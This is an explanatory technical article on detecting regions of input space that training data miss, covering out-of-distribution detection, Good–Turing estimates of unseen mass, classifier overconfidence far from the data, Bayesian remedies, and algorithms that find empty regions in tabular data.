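# Finding regions of input space that the training data miss: generated probes and out-of-distribution detection

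## Ways in which a region can be missing from training data

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a patient's record, and outputs one class from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples and then check it on further examples from the same source. This routine assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Nothing in the classifier enforces it, so the classifier returns a class for any input of the right format, however little that input resembles the training data.

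In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same 28-by-28-pixel greyscale format. No training image resembles a boot, and none of the ten digit classes is right for one. For most clothing pictures, the network spread its output probabilities over several digits, which is a usable sign that the input is unfamiliar. For some, it put most of the probability on a single digit, as it would for a clearly written 7.

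The *input space* of this network is the set of all inputs it can accept, which is every greyscale image of that size, or roughly 10^1888 images if each pixel has 256 possible shades. The *support* is the part of input space where the data-generating process, here people writing digits, can produce inputs, and it is a minute part of the whole. A *gap* is a region of input space that holds few or no training examples. *Coverage* is how much of a stated region or set of feature combinations the training data reach. A single input is *valid* if it is meaningful for the task and has a correct answer, so a sloppy 7 is valid and a boot is not. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

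### Outside the support, missed by the sample, or never combined

An image of a boot lies outside the support of a distribution of handwritten digits, so collecting more digits would never produce one. But many inputs outside the support are valid. If a team collects only photographs of dogs, it will never collect a drawing of a dog, even though people could easily label one. An auditor who discards every input outside the support will therefore discard some that the classifier should handle.

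A region can also lie inside the support but be empty because the sample missed it. Valdenegro-Toro describes "holes" in a training set of cats and dogs where certain breeds are absent. If the photographs show pets picked at random, a larger sample would eventually include a rare breed. But if they all come from one kennel that doesn't keep that breed, the breed lies outside the support, and more photographs from the kennel won't add it. The images look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to know how the team collected them.

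Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, define the problem space as all images that show a valid instance of one of the classes. By their account, an OOD input either comes from a part of this space that the training sample failed to represent or lies outside it. An audit needs both this boundary, which is based on validity, and the one above, which is based on what the process can produce.

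Lastly, a combination of features can be missing even when each feature is well represented by itself, which makes the gap easy to overlook. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses bird pictures in three groups: waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Both kinds of bird and both backgrounds appear, but no waterbird appears on land. Let $\mathcal{Z}_i^{\text{train}}$ be the values that attribute $i$ takes in training, and let $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ be the set of all combinations of those values. A missing combination belongs to $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ but not to $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$, the set of combinations in the training data. Two attributes with two values each give only four combinations, but ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million, and most data sets must leave most of them out.

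An experiment in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) shows how much missing combinations can hurt performance. The images contained small figures, or sprites, in separate slots. The training data included every sprite in every slot, but only next to one fixed sprite in the other slot. The model fitted the training distribution almost perfectly but failed when the sprites were combined freely.

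Missing combinations of feature values overlap with the other two cases. Some are impossible (a newborn with twenty years of work history), some were excluded by the collection procedure, and some are rare. They need a separate category because checking one feature at a time cannot reveal them.

### Why empty space proves little

In high dimensions, a search for empty space finds gaps everywhere. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard illustration. It takes 100 points to cover a line of length one with points no more than 0.01 apart, and a grid with the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10^10. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so the same grid would take 10^1568 points.

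What matters for a classifier in use is how often inputs arrive in a region, and volume is a poor guide to that. *Density* is probability per unit of volume at a point. The probability of a region $A$ is the density added up over its whole volume,

$$P(A) = \int_A p(x)\,dx,$$

so a region of low density can carry most of the probability if it is big enough. Consider points spread evenly through a 784-dimensional ball. The density is the same at the centre as near the surface. Yet a concentric ball with radius smaller by a fraction $\varepsilon$ holds only a share $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the volume, as Bandeira and colleagues show, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 784$ that is 0.04%. Practically every point sits in the outermost hundredth of the radius.

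Conversely, a region can look large and yet hold so little probability that reporting it as a gap would be accurate but not useful. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) considers the central part of a cube, for example the middle half along every axis. This region is very likely empty once the dimension slightly exceeds the logarithm of the sample size. In 20 dimensions it holds less than a millionth of the probability, so 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random have about a 99% chance of all missing it.

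Real data behave in a similar way. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) studied how often a new example falls inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. For points drawn evenly from a ball, the probability goes to zero as the dimension $d$ grows unless the number of points exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about $10^{13}$ at 100 dimensions. They also tested *feature space*, the internal representations that a trained network computes from its inputs. With ten randomly chosen features out of 512 from a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull. With thirty, 1% did. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so Balestriero and colleagues reject the hull as a predictor of performance.

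That result seems to conflict with Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, which call failure "almost guaranteed" once an input lies outside the training set. The two claims are compatible only if "outside" means unlike the training data in some respect relevant to the class, since nearly every input lies in an unoccupied spot. An auditor who has found an empty region still needs to know how likely inputs are to land there and whether those inputs would have correct answers.

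### Estimating the probability of the unseen

The first of those quantities has a remarkably simple estimate, at least in total. It requires the auditor to sort inputs into bins, where a bin might be a combination of age band, sex and diagnosis. Suppose 10,000 records go into such bins and 300 of them sit alone in their bin. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next record falls in a bin with no records so far is the number of these singletons, $f_1$, divided by the number of records, $n$:

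$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 3\%.$$

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, framed the problem as estimating the probability that the next animal caught belongs to a new species. He credited the key formula to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked at Bletchley Park. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), codebreaking there prompted the work.

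The fraction of records that are singletons, meaning alone in their bin, estimates the probability that a new record will land in an empty bin. If we remove one record and treat it as new, it lands in an empty bin exactly when it was a singleton, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 records. A bin with probability $p$ stays empty through $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected unseen share is $\sum p(1-p)^n$. The expected number of singletons, divided by $n$, is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The two sums differ by at most $1/n$, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

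Chance variation is the larger source of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that in the worst case the mean squared error is about $0.62/n$ for large samples, which gives a typical error of 0.8 percentage points at 10,000 records. The error is often smaller. The paper's formula for it also uses the number of bins with exactly two records. If the example had 100 such bins, the typical error would be about 0.2 points.

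The estimate gives only a total, so finding which bins are empty takes other algorithms. It also depends heavily on how the bins are drawn. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to the total probability of all bins with fewer than a chosen number of records. In 1,533 short stretches of motion-sensor data from two people, splitting 14 activities by sensor tilt gave 44 occupied bins, and splitting them by intensity of movement as well gave 78. The share of probability in thinly filled bins rose with the second split, although the data were the same. With even finer bins on a second set of sensor data, about 95% of the probability was in bins with fewer than five records. The share was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

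Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that such blind spots are a general property of deployed systems. But the match could also come from the binning, because fine enough bins push the figure towards 100% for any finite data set. Their reported figures also use each bin's observed frequency as its probability, instead of a Good–Turing estimate. Observed frequencies give every empty bin a probability of zero, so the calculation leaves out the unseen share that the method was supposed to supply.

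Their accounting of accuracy is more useful. If $B$ is the probability of the poorly covered bins, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-B)\times\text{accuracy in covered bins} + B\times\text{accuracy in the rest}.$$

Let $B$ be 3%, and let the classifier be right 98% of the time in covered bins and 60% of the time elsewhere. Overall accuracy on a test set is then 96.9%, about one point lower than if the classifier were right 98% of the time everywhere. Few developers would look for the cause of such a small drop.

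All of this assumes that new records come from the same source as the old ones and that each is drawn independently. Duplicates violate the second assumption. If every record appears twice, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, however much remains unseen. Frames from one video or repeat visits by one patient have a similar but milder effect. *Forking* (2026) reports a test of this type of estimate on ordinary text, whose words are far from independent. From about 50 million tokens (words or word fragments), the estimate predicted how often held-out text would continue a short context in a way not yet seen after it. The predictions were 86% to 94% of the measured rate. This error is tolerable, but underestimating what is missing is more dangerous than overestimating it. For sequences in which each item depends on the one before, *Just Wing It* (2024) cites conditions under which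 Good–Turing can still work. No such repair exists for a change of source, so the 3% does not apply to another hospital's patients or to boots.

### Terms for uncertainty, shift and detection

A classifier's output probabilities usually come from a *softmax*. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts it to $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the results are positive and sum to one. The largest probability is called the *confidence*. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for three classes give a confidence of 0.98. Because the classes' probabilities always sum to one, the softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these", and confidence can be high even for inputs in a region the training data miss.

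A model's low confidence can come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, adding cats improves a classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is due to noise in the data, like the scatter in repeated readings of a ruler, and taking more readings does not remove it. Gaps in the training data should raise epistemic uncertainty, but Lust and Condurache remark that in practice it is often impossible to tell which kind caused a given error.

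Differences between training data and later inputs come in two main forms. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. Drawings of dogs in place of photographs are an example. Under *semantic shift*, new classes appear. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them, so a detector that passes such a benchmark may never have been tested on a missing breed or an odd combination of known features. An input can also be rare without any shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that outliers may simply come from low-density parts of the training distribution.

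*Near OOD* inputs resemble the training data and are harder to detect than *far OOD* inputs, which do not resemble it. For a model that reads digits, handwritten letters are near OOD and images of boots are far OOD.

Researchers grade detectors mostly by two numbers. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5. The digit network reached 0.97 against clothing when the spread of its output probabilities was used as the score. *FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports both measures, as is common. A detector with an AUROC of 0.97 can in principle have an FPR@95 of almost 60%, if it scores the most unfamiliar 5% of in-distribution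 inputs as more unfamiliar than most of the OOD inputs.

### Three kinds of generator

Testing a gap in the training data requires inputs from that gap, and random pixels produce only static. Generative models instead learn from examples to produce new, similar inputs, often from a *latent space*, a lower-dimensional space of codes.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has two networks. An encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and code distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution, so that a random code drawn from the standard normal decodes into a plausible new input.

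A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes into inputs, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these inputs from real examples. The two networks train against each other. Salehi and colleagues list mode collapse among the known problems of GANs. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few types of output and misses the rest of the data.

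A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that its developers have added to training examples in varying amounts. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image or, in models that work in a latent space, as a compressed version of the image.

A *probe* is a generated input used to test whether a region lacks training data and how the classifier behaves there. A *generated outlier* is a synthetic input or feature vector that developers add to training as an example of what lies outside the data.

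## Why classifiers are confident where they have no data

A classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its raw scores (*logits*). Training pushes the correct class's logit above the others at the training examples. Standard training does not directly constrain the logits at other inputs, so confidence there depends on the kind of function the network computes. The effect is different for inputs far outside the data than for inputs between the classes.

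### Far from the data

Consider a classifier that takes a single number $x$ and has two logits, $x$ and $-x$. For positive $x$, its confidence is

$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}},$$

which is 0.88 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=5$. If all the training examples lie between −2 and 2, this classifier is most confident where it has no examples.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that nearly every network built from *ReLU* units behaves this way. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay at zero, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. Input space therefore divides into regions, and in region $r$ the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=V^{r}x+a^{r}$,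 where each row of $V^{r}$ holds the slopes of one class's logit. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns of zero and non-zero units, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

By the theorem, if no two classes have identical slopes in any region, then for almost every input $x$, the confidence at the scaled input $\alpha x$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

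The proof follows the ray of points $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin. Once the ray has left a region it can't come back, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that region too. There are only finitely many regions to cross, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. Let $v_k$ be the slopes and $a_k$ the constant for class $k$ in this last region. The logit of class $k$ is then $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ multiplies each slope by the matching input value and adds up the results. If $k^*$ is the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$, its lead over another class $l$ is

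$$m_l(\alpha)=\alpha\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_{k^*}-a_l .$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the constants stay the same, so the lead grows without limit. (Ties for the largest value are possible, but only for a set of inputs with zero volume, hence "almost every".) The confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-m_l(\alpha)}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

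This argument doesn't use the training data, so it also holds for a network with random weights. The assumption about slopes fails where the network's output is constant, but Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it otherwise. They also show that the softmax alone does not cause this confidence. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, the bumps shrink to almost zero, so the logits become nearly equal and every class gets about the same probability.

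A common remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, in which developers divide all logits by a number $T$, chosen so that confidence fits held-out examples from the same source as the training data. With $T=10$, the classifier above has a confidence of only 0.73 at $x=5$, but 0.99995 at $x=50$, because the gap between the logits grows more slowly but still grows. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so a detector that flags low confidence could make the same decisions as before with an adjusted threshold.

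Other uncertainty scores have a related problem. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, let a single feature, such as one laboratory value in a patient's record, grow without limit. Under similarly mild conditions, the scores they studied settle at a fixed level. The result also covers averages over several networks. Far enough out, each network typically puts almost all its probability on one class, so their average stops changing. It looks certain if the networks happen to agree and uncertain if they split.

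Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the ray soon leaves the space of images and the theorem no longer applies. To test how much protection this gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a normally trained network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). They then capped every value above 1 at 1, which made the results valid images again. Over 98% of these images still got a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 28, capping sets about 96% of values to 1, so the SVHN network was typically confident about an almost blank white image.

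### Between the classes

A classifier can also be confident in a gap between regions of data. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −2 to −1, the other occupies the interval from 1 to 2, and the trained classifier has a logit difference of $10x$. Its confidence is 0.99995 at $x=1$, where the data begin, and still 0.993 at $x=0.5$, halfway to the decision boundary at zero. Confidence falls below 0.95 only for $x$ between about −0.29 and 0.29, so over 70% of the gap has a confidence of at least 0.95, which most users would take as a firm answer.

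The steep slope comes from the training loss. The usual *cross-entropy* loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At $x=1$, a logit difference of $x$ gives a loss of 0.31, while $10x$ gives 0.00005 and $20x$ even less. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) shows that once the network classifies an example correctly, enlarging its logits by a common factor lowers the loss without changing the answer, so training keeps enlarging them. The paper also reports that logits grew during training for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The slope stays finite because developers eventually stop training, and many add a penalty on large weights. But each doubling of the slope halves the part of the gap where the network is uncertain.

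The data also do not determine where in the gap the boundary lies. A second classifier with a logit difference of $40(x-0.75)$ fits the two intervals just as well, and its lowest confidence on any training point is also 0.99995. It assigns $x=0.5$ to the left-hand class with a confidence of 0.99995, whereas the first assigns it to the right-hand class with 0.993. Testing on more examples from the two intervals would not reveal this disagreement.

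*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect with five trained networks. The one-dimensional training set has no examples between −2 and 2, and its labels are ambiguous near −4 and 4. At the ambiguous points, all five networks spread their probability over the classes. In the gap, some networks do the same and others are nearly certain, although all five had the same training data. A single network's low confidence is therefore a reasonable sign of ambiguous labels in this example, but its high confidence is weak evidence that there were any training data near the input.

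Comparing the networks reveals uncertainty that their individual predictions don't show. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for two classes it runs from 0 to 1 bit. At $x=0.5$, the two classifiers above have an average entropy of 0.03 bits, so each gives nearly all its probability to one class. Averaging their probabilities before computing the entropy gives almost exactly one half for each class and an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.97 bits, called the *mutual information*, measures how much the classifiers disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the five-network example, mutual information is high only in the gap, while the entropy of the averaged probabilities is also high at the ambiguous points.

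Suppose the averaged predictions of several networks have equal entropy on inputs A and B, but the networks disagree more about A. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the average entropy of the individual networks must then be lower for A. At least one network is therefore more certain about A than about B, even though the group has less evidence about A. A developer who trained only one network might have ended up with that one.

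Independently trained networks don't always disagree on inputs outside their training data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites work in which agreement on out-of-distribution inputs rises linearly with agreement on in-distribution inputs across many kinds of shift. Low disagreement is poor evidence that a region contains training data, because networks with similar designs and the same data can extrapolate into a gap in the same way.

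### Measured confidence on unrelated images

Hein and colleagues measured how confident ordinary networks are on unrelated pictures, which the constructed examples don't show. Their networks had standard training, including a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated many of the same comparisons in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. The table gives the mean confidence for each kind of input.

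| Training data | Test inputs | Hein and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Own test images | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Handwritten letters | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | Clothing | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| | Noise | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Own test images | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | House numbers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| | Noise | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Own test images | 0.75 | 0.83 |
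| | House numbers | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Noise | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Tang and colleagues followed a later recipe for the noise, which may explain part of the difference in those rows. Mean confidence is usually lower on unrelated images than on the network's own test images, so confidence helps somewhat to tell them apart. But mean confidence on unrelated images is still far above the 0.10 with ten classes, or 0.01 with a hundred, that a network should give when it has no basis for an answer. Confidence scores for the two kinds of images also overlap heavily. For the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, FPR@95 was 78% on the house numbers and 82% on the noise.

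On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the drop is bigger. Tang and colleagues report a mean confidence of 0.80 on ImageNet's own test images and between 0.36 and 0.48 on five collections of other photographs. Even so, FPR@95 on those collections was between 53% and 72%. These figures show that ordinary training still has this effect, but they come from a ResNet-50, a 2015 design, and the newest vision models may behave differently. Confidence on familiar inputs has become extreme. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median above 0.99999 for its CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary evaluation images, and attributes such overconfidence to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes.

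In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, across eight data sets of images and text. For a classifier, the constant is close to each class's share of the training labels, which is the best guess without seeing the input. This is the best evidence against the common view that networks are wildly overconfident. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The better this model did, the closer the classifier's predictions came to the constant.

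Their explanation is that a trained layer responds mainly to the directions in feature space that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input has less of its representation in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which roughly reproduce the class shares in the training data. This doesn't contradict Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit. Rotating a digit or adding noise to a photograph changes the input only within bounds.

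The table partly fits this account. The MNIST network of Tang and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.11 on noise, almost an even split over ten digits. But their CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise than on its own test images. The drift therefore seems to be a real tendency, but an auditor can't count on it for a particular network and gap. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when it will occur, and they found that it doesn't hold for adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to produce a certain output.

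In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) randomly mutated images and kept those that raised a network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that looked like static but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations of mutating single pixels, its median confidence across a thousand classes was about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that generated the images, a method that favoured symmetrical and repetitive patterns. The median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations. Many of the patterns contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, and two separately trained networks both classified some of them with 99.99% confidence.

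Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from ordinary pictures instead, and changed them heavily while keeping the network's original answer. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence stayed at about 1.0 while the object turned into coloured noise. A separately trained network still gave the original label for about 49% of the most heavily changed pictures. In a pilot study, five people did worse than the network on such images, though five is too few for a precise figure.

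These searches find the worst cases, while the means in the table come from unrelated, unoptimised images. When Hein and colleagues let a search change each pixel of their noise images by up to 0.3, mean confidence rose to 1.00 for all four networks they tested. An auditor who searches for high-confidence probes will therefore nearly always find them, but will learn little from them about how the classifier treats a typical input from the gap.

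### Averaging over possible weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, even where many others would fit the data equally well. A *Bayesian* treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the network's predictions over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) examines how this affects the theorem about distant inputs. The paper mostly uses a *Laplace approximation*, which takes a trained network and puts a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

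The classifier with logits $x$ and $-x$ shows how this works. Its logit difference is $wx$ with $w=2$. Now let $w$ vary around 2 with standard deviation $s$. A standard approximation gives the averaged confidence as $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

$$z=\frac{2x}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}s^2x^2}} .$$

For large $x$, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $x$, so $z$ levels off at about $3.19/s$. With $s=1$, the confidence never goes above 0.96. Raising $s$ to 4 lowers this limit to 0.69, but it also lowers the confidence at $x=1$, where there are data, from 0.88 to 0.68.

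Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a ceiling on confidence exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer's weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The decision boundary doesn't move, so accuracy is unchanged. They tested this with networks that distinguished pairs of easily confused classes, using noise images scaled up a hundredfold as inputs. The plain networks had a mean confidence of about 99% or more on these images, and temperature scaling left it at 96% or more. With a distribution over the last layer's weights, mean confidence fell to between 51% and 68%, where 50% is the minimum. It also fell on the ordinary test images, from between 94% and 100% to between 67% and 81%.

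The proof does not extend to more than two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise scaled up two thousandfold, the last-layer method cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 99% to 17% but left the MNIST network's at 99.9%. A version that covers all layers, which takes more computation, brought the MNIST figure down to 56%. The effect was smaller on realistic inputs. With the last-layer method, the MNIST network's confidence on handwritten letters fell from 82% to 70%. Kristiadi and colleagues also used noise images to choose how wide the distribution should be, so the method relied partly on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

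A ceiling on confidence far from the data does not apply between clusters of data, where the approximation matters a great deal. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the popular *mean-field* approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others, can fail badly there. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks with one hidden layer on predicting a number, not a class, using two clusters of points in five dimensions. Both the mean-field networks and those that used dropout, which averages over random deletions of units, were often more certain between the clusters than at them. Exact calculation, which is possible for infinitely wide networks, correctly gave more uncertainty between them.

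Adding layers reduces this failure to some extent. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the proof of the failure covers only networks with a single hidden layer. In the paper's experiment, a mean-field network with three layers was clearly uncertain between the clusters, though less so than a much slower method that comes close to the exact answer. An auditor who relies on a Bayesian network to reveal gaps should therefore first test it on a gap made by withholding data, because some Bayesian methods are uncertain in such gaps and others are confident.

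### When confidence in a gap is correct

High confidence without nearby data is not always an error. In the two-interval example, the classifier's answer at $x=0.5$, given with a confidence of 0.993, is correct if the true rule assigns all positive numbers to the right-hand class, but wrong if the true boundary is at 0.75. Generalising means being right about inputs that were not in the training set. Nearly every new image lies where there is no training data, so a classifier that was unsure about all such inputs would be useless.

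The network in the fooling-image experiments was sometimes right about images far from its training data. On the website Picbreeder, visitors used the same kind of pattern-generating network to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and they named the results. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the ImageNet network, which had trained on photographs, on some of these artificial images, its first answer was often related to the name a person had given. The examples were chosen to make this point, so they don't provide a success rate. But the same kind of generator also produced the baseball pattern, which no person would recognise, and the network could be confident about both kinds of image.

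Making a network uncertain in every gap in its training data would lower its confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Several of the shifted data sets that Kang and colleagues used, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, consist of valid inputs that people can label easily. When a network's predicted probabilities for a sketch of a dog move towards the class proportions in the training data, its confidence falls even though the sketch has a correct label. Finding out which of the two classifiers is right at $x=0.5$ requires obtaining an input there and labelling it.

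## Finding empty regions in tables of features

An auditor must find a gap in the training data before testing a classifier there. Gaps are easiest to find in a table, such as a set of patient records with one row per patient and one column per feature. Each column has a meaning, so the auditor can describe a gap in words, such as "over 80, on dialysis and taking drug A". The data team then knows which patients to look for, and a doctor can say whether such patients exist.

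Liu, Ku and Hsu (1997), in *Discovering Interesting Holes in Data*, proposed an early algorithm for finding empty regions, which they called holes. It was slow, produced a huge number of holes, worked only with continuous features and required every hole to be completely empty. To avoid these problems, Liu, Wang and colleagues (1998), in *Using Decision Tree Induction for Discovering Holes in Data*, turned the search into a classification task for a decision tree.

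### Synthetic points and a decision tree

A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, for example at "age above 60", and then splits the resulting groups again. Each final group, called a leaf, covers a box-shaped region described by the splits that lead to it. To find gaps, the auditor scatters synthetic points evenly over the range of every feature and trains a tree to distinguish them from the real records. A leaf with many synthetic points and few or no real ones is a gap.

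Suppose a table has 1,000 records and two features, $x$ and $y$, which both run from 0 to 1. The records are spread evenly, except that none has both $x$ above 0.7 and $y$ above 0.6. The auditor adds 1,000 synthetic points. The empty corner takes up $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ of the square, so about 120 of them land there.

The best first split is at $x = 0.7$. About 795 real and 700 synthetic points lie to its left, and about 205 real and 300 synthetic points lie to its right. The tree then splits the right-hand group at $y = 0.6$. All 205 real points fall below this line, along with 180 synthetic ones. The leaf above it holds 120 synthetic points and no real ones, so the tree describes the gap as "$x$ above 0.7 and $y$ above 0.6".

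The tree can also find gaps that contain stray records. A single record in the middle of the corner would halve the largest completely empty rectangle there, but a leaf with 120 synthetic points and one real record is still clearly a gap.

This method can find gaps that involve only a few features, but it can fail completely when a gap depends on many features at once. In 20 dimensions, a corner that spans half of each side has only about a millionth of the volume. With 1,000 synthetic points, the expected number in that corner is 0.001, so the tree will almost certainly have none to find there. The auditor would need about 100 million points to put 100 of them in the corner. A gap that involves only two of the 20 features is no harder to hit than before. The corner with $x$ above 0.7 and $y$ above 0.6 still takes up 12% of the volume if the other 18 features can have any value.

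The tree can miss even a gap that involves only two features, because it chooses one split at a time. Suppose features $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 1, and every record has one of them above 0.5 and the other below it. Half of the square is empty, yet any single split on $x$ or $y$ leaves the same ratio of real to synthetic points on both sides, so no first split helps separate them.

Skewed features cause a different problem. If most incomes are below $100,000 and one is $5 million, nearly all evenly spread synthetic points have incomes that almost nobody has. The auditor can instead draw each feature's synthetic values at random from its recorded values, separately from the other features. If there are as many synthetic points as records, the number of synthetic points in a leaf then estimates how many records would be there if the features were unrelated.

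### Growing empty boxes

Another approach looks for large empty boxes directly. An exact search quickly becomes impractical, because the number of boxes that can't be enlarged without taking in a record can grow like $n^{k-1}$ for $n$ records and $k$ features. With 1,000 records and five features, that is up to about $10^{12}$ boxes. Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie (2017), in *Big Holes in Big Data*, replaced the exact search with a random one:

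1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and list its distinct values in order.
2. Pick a random point. On each feature, find the nearest recorded values below and above it. These values bound a small box that contains no records.
3. Extend the sides of the box, taking the features in random order, until every side meets a record or the edge of the space.
4. Repeat, and stop after a set number of boxes in a row without a new largest one. Ignore boxes with a volume below $1/n$, since even evenly spaced records leave gaps of about that size.

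Growing one box takes at most on the order of $k^2n^2$ comparisons, or about 25 million for 1,000 records and five features. On four small public data sets, the random search found the same largest box as the exact 1997 algorithm. On one of these data sets, with 4,339 records and five features, the random search took 3.6 seconds, while the exact algorithm took five and a half hours.

How the box grows in step 3 largely determines what the search finds. One strategy extends the box as far as possible along one feature before moving to the next. No record's value for any feature falls within the starting box's range, so the box can usually stretch across the full range of every feature but the last. The result is a gap between two neighbouring values of a single feature, such as an age that nobody in the table has. In the two-feature example, this strategy would typically return a strip about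 a thousandth as wide as the square. Another strategy extends all sides by equal amounts. Starting near the middle of the empty corner, it would find roughly the whole corner.

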